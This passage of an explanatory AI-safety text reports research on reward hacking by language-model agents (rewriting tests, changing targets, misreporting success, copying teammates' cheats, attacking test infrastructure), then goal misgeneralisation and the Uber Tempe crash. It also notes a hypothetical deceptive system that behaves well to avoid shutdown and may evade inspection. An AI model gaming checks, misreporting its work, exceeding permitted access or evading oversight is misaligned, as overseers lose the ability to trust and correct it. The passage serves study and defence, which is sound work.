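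If the task is to combine the numbers 3, 5 and 7 to make 26, an honest answer is 3 × 7 + 5. An agent could instead change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The written reward R is 1 if the test passes. The true reward R*, which the agent never receives, is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, so the agent has cheated when R = 1 and R* = 0.

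Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly on R. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have used the loophole.

They then added a common preliminary step, training the models to imitate solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, but the test could not detect cheating, so about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200 examples, were cheats. After imitating this set, the models still almost never cheated. But several started to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, although it had imitated the same solutions.

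In a separate experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats from 5% to 20%. Models given the smallest share of cheats took longest to start cheating. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating on its own, changed the target.

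The models also cheated on ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among the solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded the expected answers rose from 4% before all this training to 41% after it. This share would also rise if training had made the model worse at honest programming, but honest passes would have had to fall by about 94% to explain the whole increase. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model identified the cheats, and it did not always agree with human judges. The models cheated differently here than in the puzzles, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to rewrite a test file.

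Cheating can also spread between agents without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their team's submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

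Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. So although an agent could reasonably take an accepted cheat as a sign that such solutions are allowed, this can't fully explain the copying. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Catching a cheat may therefore do little to prevent more cheating if it stays in a record that other agents can read.

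### Current rates

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8%, the highest, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

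The average covers 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%. The tracker is good evidence that the top and bottom of the list differ greatly, but it doesn't reliably rank models with similar scores.

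It also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. This is closer to a harmful side effect, like the cleaning robot breaking a vase, than to fooling a grader.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted part of a simulated network. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model attempted to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that ran the test. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives attempt rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear trend with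 capability and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. It believes that none of the attempts succeeded undetected in its published results.

Rates from everyday work are lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted a test it could not convert. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because test designers usually choose situations that give agents an opportunity and a reason to cheat, and many real sessions offer neither.

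### Whether the tests are fair

A high rate of specification gaming may partly reflect an unclear or artificial test. In one of the multiple-choice settings, the prompt tells the model which wrong answer will earn the most points. Few users would write such a prompt, and a model might take it as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accepted less realistic settings because they were easy to run. They also acknowledge that their instructions may be ambiguous, but note that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the specification. This shows that a model can behave as the designers intended, but the other models may still have understood the instructions differently.

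Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested OpenAI's Astra model at chess. Hoang told the model in the prompt that the test measured "your ability" to beat the best chess programs. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 of them and never disclosed that it had used the engine. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what the model could work out by its own reasoning. In five further games, Astra did not use the engine and lost.

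A change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few games. The reason for the change is less certain. Astra may have misunderstood the first prompt, or the definition may have worked as a prohibition. Misunderstanding does not fully explain why Astra never mentioned the engine, although a model that considered it an ordinary tool might not have thought it worth mentioning. Many of AISI's results are ambiguous in the same way. When asked about an attempt to cheat, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI says that some may have misunderstood the rules.

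A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. But companies let outsiders see only part of most models' reasoning, so the models may have recognised tests more often than the researchers could tell.

Some evidence comes from situations that nobody designed to tempt agents into cheating. Thaman modelled the benchmark's original environment on common practice, in which agents can often read the test files, and added no weaknesses to it. AISI once misconfigured a task by mistake, making it impossible to solve, and a model responded by running code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than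 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. These cases show that agents also cheat outside artificial puzzles, but they cannot show how often.

### Remedies

Improving the test environment had the largest effect and the fewest drawbacks. Thaman hid the grader's files, made the checks stricter and verified each step. Across the 13 models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Part of the drop in exploits was inevitable, because an agent can't copy answers from a file it can't reach. The models themselves hadn't changed and might still exploit other weaknesses they found. Thaman expects such repairs to become less effective as models discover subtler exploits.

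A developer could instead have another model read the agent's logs. Meta's HackBench tests this on 169 long records of AI research agents, most with artificially inserted cheats. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that a record contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. Reading only the agent's own explanations is not enough, because in Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning stated no rationale for 28% of their exploits.

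Clearer instructions reduced gaming in some settings. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip any data-entry task they could not do, gaming fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. A similar option was less effective in programming. Prompts that prohibited the specific exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but were also less effective in programming. The researchers knew exactly which exploit to prohibit, which ordinary users would not.

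Khalifa and colleagues compared several changes to the training of Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained to imitate the contaminated examples. Instructions not to alter the tests reduced cheating but damaged honest performance, and with the stricter version the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means instructing the model to use the loophole during training and removing that instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated cheating after training, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

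Penalizing cheats worked better. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failure 0, and a cheat 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the size of the penalty. The model kept improving at the puzzles, and larger penalties reduced cheating more. The effect carried over to HumanEval, where the share of cheats fell from 38% to 15%.

Removing the cheats from the examples before the model imitated them worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy. This remedy requires a reliable way to recognise a false solution, which is easy in arithmetic but often difficult elsewhere. It also would not have stopped the two models that learned to cheat without seeing any examples.

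A penalty might help such models, but it requires a detector that works during training. In Countdown-Code, comparing the files before and after is enough, because an honest agent has no reason to change the test or the target. In real software projects, agents often have to edit tests, so the detector would have to distinguish legitimate edits from cheating.

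## Out-of-distribution generalisation failures

In Countdown-Code, agents cheated because a faulty test rewarded cheating. An agent can also go wrong when its training rewarded only good behaviour. Training corrects a system only in the situations in its training data, so its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises what it has learned.

Developers usually test a trained system on examples they set aside at random before training. This catches a system that has memorised its training examples. But the set-aside examples come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same kinds of situation, so a high score is weak evidence about how the system will perform in new kinds of situation.

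### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability that a system meets input x and that the right answer is y. There are two ways to factor it:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The three kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. Such a filter can face all three kinds.

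- In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The new user is a student who receives different emails from the office workers in the training data but agrees with them about what is spam.
- In *label shift*, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Spam rises from 20% to 60% of all messages but looks the same as before.
- In *concept shift*, p(y | x) changes. The new user wants the shop newsletters that earlier users marked as spam.

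Label shift is fairly easy to correct if the new class proportions are known. Suppose the filter gives a message a 50% chance of being spam when 20% of mail is spam. Because the prior odds of spam are one to four, the message must be four times as likely to occur in spam as in ordinary mail. When 60% of mail is spam, the prior odds are 1.5 to one, so the message's odds of being spam become 1.5 × 4, or six to one, a probability of 86%. No such calculation can correct for concept shift, because only the new user knows which newsletters are welcome.

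### Two rules with the same training score

A system can fail in a new setting even if the right answers have not changed. Shah and colleagues explain this with two settings of a model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Let s be the score of the resulting rule f on a set of data. Misgeneralisation can happen when

s(f_θ₁, D_train) ≈ s(f_θ₂, D_train), but f_θ₁ and f_θ₂ behave differently on D_test

Which rule the developers get depends on chance and on the model's built-in tendencies, its *inductive bias*.

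In one example, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight, and every alternative had a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict both choices just as well, but they give higher scores to expensive flights and night flights.

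After training, the assistant is offered two non-stop flights, a day flight at a price of 3 and a night flight at a price of 9. The flights score −3 and −12 under Alice's weights, but 3 and 11 under the learned weights. The assistant therefore books the more expensive night flight, although it never made a mistake in training.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically. The paper shows the effect of inductive bias with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. A simple neural network learned to classify the shapes by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network, which looks for the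 same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have learned this rule.

### Cows, camels and backgrounds

Suppose that in a set of training photographs of cows and camels, 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. A rule that labels grass "cow" and sand "camel" is right 95% of the time. In new photographs where each animal is equally likely to be on either background, the same rule is right 50% of the time. If all the cows are on sand and all the camels are on grass, it is always wrong. The rule also mislabelled every such animal in training, but they made up only 5% of the photographs.

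When a classifier trained on images of camels on sand is shown cows on sand, the change is covariate shift, because a cow on sand is still a cow. For a system that looks only at the background, however, it amounts to concept shift, because sand no longer indicates a camel.

Neural networks learn a lot from image backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained on backgrounds alone sorted ordinary photographs into nine categories with about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

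A network can rely on the background even when the animal's shape would give it a perfect score. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two causes of this in simple linear classifiers. The geometric cause is that separating a large group by shape takes larger weights than separating a few exceptions, so a classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for the majority. The statistical cause is that gradient descent learns a frequent pattern quickly and then takes very long to discard it.

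A small calculation shows the statistical cause. Let shape be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let background be +2 for grass and −2 for sand. The classifier multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes each in proportion to how well its feature matches the right answer on average. That is 1 for shape and 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for background, which matches the animal in 95% of training examples. A cow on sand now scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the classifier calls it a camel. Enough further training would correct this, but training may stop before then.

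If the background values were +1 and −1 instead, the same cow would score 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and get the right label. The background is equally predictive in both cases, and only the strength of its signal differs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found a similar effect in experiments with real networks, which relied more on the background when it was clear, and more on the bird in the picture when the bird was large or the background was noisy.

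*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. About 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background, according to *ExMap* (2024). Only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 97.3% on test images with the same mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had fitted even the rare training examples without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

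### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers determine only this difference. It is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. But with the first pair of values about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 4.5%.

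They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

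| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies that scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs differed much more on pixelated ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. The copies differed much less on ObjectNet, which is closer to a new kind of situation than to a disturbance, but still more than random errors would explain.

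D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict in the data between scoring well and behaving as intended. In such a conflict, a misleading pattern contains information that the rest of the input lacks, so a model must use it to get the highest score, and every retrained copy has the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a model that behaves as intended can score just as high, but training may produce a different one. Developers can then test several copies on the situations they care about and keep the best.

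### A bound on the error in a new setting

Under some conditions, it is possible to limit how much worse a system can get. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of a rule h in the source setting, where it was trained, and ε_T(h) its error rate in the target setting, where it will be used. Ben-David and colleagues proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

H is the set of rules the system could have learned. The middle term measures how different the two settings are for those rules. Two rules in H may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and the term is the largest such difference across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, over both settings, that any single rule in H can achieve.

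In the cow example, let H contain only the shape rule and the background rule. They disagree on 5% of the training photographs and on 50% of photographs with uninformative backgrounds, so the middle term is 0.45. The shape rule is always right, so λ is zero. For the background rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, which is exactly its error rate. For the shape rule, the bound is 0.45, although its error rate is zero. The bound has to hold for every rule in H, so it can be far above the error rate of a good one.

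Developers can measure the error in the source setting, but the other terms are harder to measure. Measuring λ requires correct labels from the target setting, which developers often lack. If a spam filter's new user disagrees with the old ones about what counts as spam, λ may be large, and developers couldn't detect this from unlabelled emails, however many they had.

The middle term requires only unlabelled inputs, but developers must collect them before they deploy the system. Computing the term exactly is also impractical for most sets of rules, and estimating it from samples adds a further term to the bound:

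4 × √( (2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of samples from each setting, v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules in H are, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million samples from each setting, v = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.68. For a large neural network, v is far higher and the bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the error rate.

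Other versions have the same difficulty. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound with separate terms for covariate shift and concept shift, which Tian calls posterior drift. Separating them helps explain a failure, but the concept-shift term still depends on the right answers in the new setting.

### The misleading guide

Error rates do not show whether a system has lost its skills or is using them to do the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues give an example of goal misgeneralisation in which an agent with an unreliable guide failed in both ways, in different tests. The agent had to move through a simulated landscape of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It gained points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. During training, the guide, a partner program, often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it,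 although following itself earned no points.

When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, an example of capability misgeneralisation. In another test, they kept the view normal but replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it competently around the obstacles, kept losing points and scored far below an agent that moved at random. Its input included the points it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

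An agent that does nothing would usually score about zero in this game. Marklund and colleagues would use that score as the baseline for deciding whether an agent did harm, and only the competent agent scored far below it.

### CoinRun and Monster Gridworld

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

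An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that kept moving right, with some jumps, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues tested more directly whether their agent ignored the coin. They made the coin invisible, and the agent's reward barely changed.

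More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to go for the coin if it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In the version by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

An agent's own actions can also create the unfamiliar situation. In Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 board starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earns 1 point, and meeting a monster without a shield loses 1 point. If the agent has a shield, the shield and the monster both disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes.

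There were almost always monsters left in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25 steps had little reason to learn that shields can become useless. In the longer test, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it got fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour was somewhere between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

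In another of their grids, which held at most ten trees, an agent earned points by chopping trees down. The chance of a new tree growing was about 29% per step with nine trees standing, but only one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping as fast as possible did no damage. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long period before learning to leave some standing.

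Language models can make a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning on the task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown letters, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6. It had apparently learned to produce at least one question before answering. Gopher is an old model, so this is weak evidence about how often current models make such mistakes.

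### What counts as evidence of a goal

When Shah and colleagues describe these agents as having goals, they mean only that the agents' behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. Their definition does not require desire or a representation of the goal inside the network.

Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical test. It compares two explanations of an observed path τ. Either an agent is heading for one of several possible goals R, or a "device" is following a fixed rule d that reacts to whatever is in front of it:

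p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over devices

η is the weight each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent explanation fits its paths better on average than the device explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old location were about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For random paths, the calculated probability of an agent was only 7%. Langosco and colleagues had scripted these paths, so the experiment confirms that the formula separates clear cases but provides no evidence about trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, where even listing the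 possible goals is hard.

Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the *critic*, the part of the system that predicts future reward during training, had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, and gave the highest value to positions just before the wall.

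In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the training reward did not specify.

Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, it would be misleading to say that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin. The finding also raises a difficulty for Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires that the system could achieve the intended goal with a little tuning.

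The experiment by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that CoinRun agents at least partly meet this condition. They trained an agent for 100,000 further steps, about 0.05% of the usual 200 million, with a better estimate of the reward. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, a clear improvement for so little training, but still missed it in more than a quarter.

The case for attributing a goal to a system is strongest when the goal predicts the system's behaviour in a test that nobody has yet run. "Move right" correctly predicted the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall, and "reach the wall" did not. This is a good reason to describe the agent's goal as "move right", but it does not show that the network contains anything like an intention.

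### More varied training and its limits

The repairs in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld were easy because the designers knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues consider knowing what to vary the main difficulty. Training data have countless features that never change, such as the absence of a pandemic, and nobody can list in advance all those that might matter.

If designers do know which pattern is misleading, they can use it to divide the training data into groups and train for the worst group instead of the average:

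minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) | g ]

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group. Sagawa and colleagues found that it had little effect on some datasets when the network could fit every training example, because every group's training loss was already close to zero. Stopping training early made it far more effective. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, from 60.0% with ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.2%. Early stopping without group DRO reduced worst-group accuracy to 6.7%.

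A more recent comparison, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), lists 91.4% for group DRO and 74.9% for ordinary training on the same dataset. But protection against one misleading pattern may not extend to other changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group. One remedy had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original data by a small margin, but that accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

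Designers can train agents to reduce *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one CoinRun level out of 1,000. An agent that always misses the coin there loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct the mistake. But its regret in that level is as large as it can be, so training that minimises the worst regret will concentrate on that level.

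*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In gridworlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret. The method also needs some unusual levels among those available for training.

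Another approach is to ask a person which goal was meant. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. Their software then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. The 71.70% result depended on this choice. Without it, the agent pursued both goals and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Two of the five researchers, including Armstrong, work for the company that owns the method. The paper's title refers to solving goal misgeneralisation, which overstates these results.

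### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot prepare a system for every situation, they can try to make it stop or ask for help in unfamiliar ones. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unusual each input is, and the system abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of the flagged inputs will be unfamiliar.

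One way to get such a score is to train several copies of a model and see whether they disagree. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures on average. But they also disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the same categories, so a system that abstained at every disagreement would reject many ordinary photographs too. Like redundant classifiers, this method also misses shared errors. For example, copies that all rely on the background will agree that a cow on sand is a camel.

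Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent hand over to a supervisor, which consistently improved the results. However, the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked for help too late, after the agent had made a mistake. If the network does not represent the coin, a detector that reads only that network's internal state will not flag a coin in the wrong place. A detector that processes the input separately might do better, but it would need a way to tell which unusual features matter.

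### Scale and pretraining

Current models learn from far more varied data than the agents in these experiments did. A model trained on billions of pictures from the web has probably seen cows on beaches, so fewer situations are new to it. The BiT results support this, since BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. But BiT was larger and trained on more data, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Copies of BiT also varied more than copies of ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast, so pretraining did not remove underspecification. Geirhos and colleagues expected this, because a larger dataset can contain the same misleading patterns as a smaller one.

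The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed and mostly indirect. Robustness tests by Li and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues weakly suggest that the strongest models keep more of their competence when conditions change, but Saxena and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size. None of these experiments tested whether a model that stays competent pursues the intended goal.

Greater capability may not make it easier to tell whether a system has learned the intended goal. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems, one with the intended goal and one with a different goal that behaves well only because its developers would otherwise shut it down. The two behave identically throughout training, so developers cannot tell them apart by scoring their outputs, however large the models are. Shah and colleagues suggest examining a network's internal computations as well as its outputs,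 though they warn that a deceptive system might learn to evade those methods too.

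## Accidents with self-driving cars

In CoinRun, researchers could change a level and rerun the game until they had a good idea of what the agent had learned. Investigators of self-driving car accidents can experiment much less, so they have to rely on recordings, company documents and interviews. They usually find several faults, some of which would have done no harm alone.

### The Tempe crash

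On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

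The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the path of a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle from its earlier positions and a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new.

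| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
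| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

The car detected the woman from about 350 feet away, early enough to avoid hitting her. She then walked roughly 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, an ordinary walking pace, so a simple projection from her successive positions would have shown well before the impact that she would be in the car's lane. The software could not make this projection because it kept discarding her earlier positions.

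The changing labels suggest a robustness failure, because the correct label stayed the same while the car's view of the woman changed. But if the training data contained few people pushing bicycles across a road at night, it was an out-of-distribution failure. The NTSB does not describe the training data, so it is hard to say which class the failure belongs to.

The path prediction is easier to classify as a specification failure, because the software followed rules that left out something its designers should have wanted. Uber's designers had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The designers almost certainly knew of the problem, since Uber trained its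 operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held back its braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, called *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

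The car's braking limits were a problem as well as the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its usual limits, it would have hit the woman at a little over 30 mph instead of 39 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

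The braking rules were another specification failure, since they gave no value to reducing the speed of a collision. But Uber had chosen them deliberately and relied on the operator to brake, so the software cannot be assessed separately from the operator.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how the woman moved. Its system avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found in a physical test that a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The Volvo system was therefore a useful backup against robustness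 failures, and Uber had not replaced all of its functions.

The operator was the remaining safeguard, but an app on her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. This was an assurance failure, because the person responsible for stopping the car was not watching it.

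### Safety culture and over-reliance on automation

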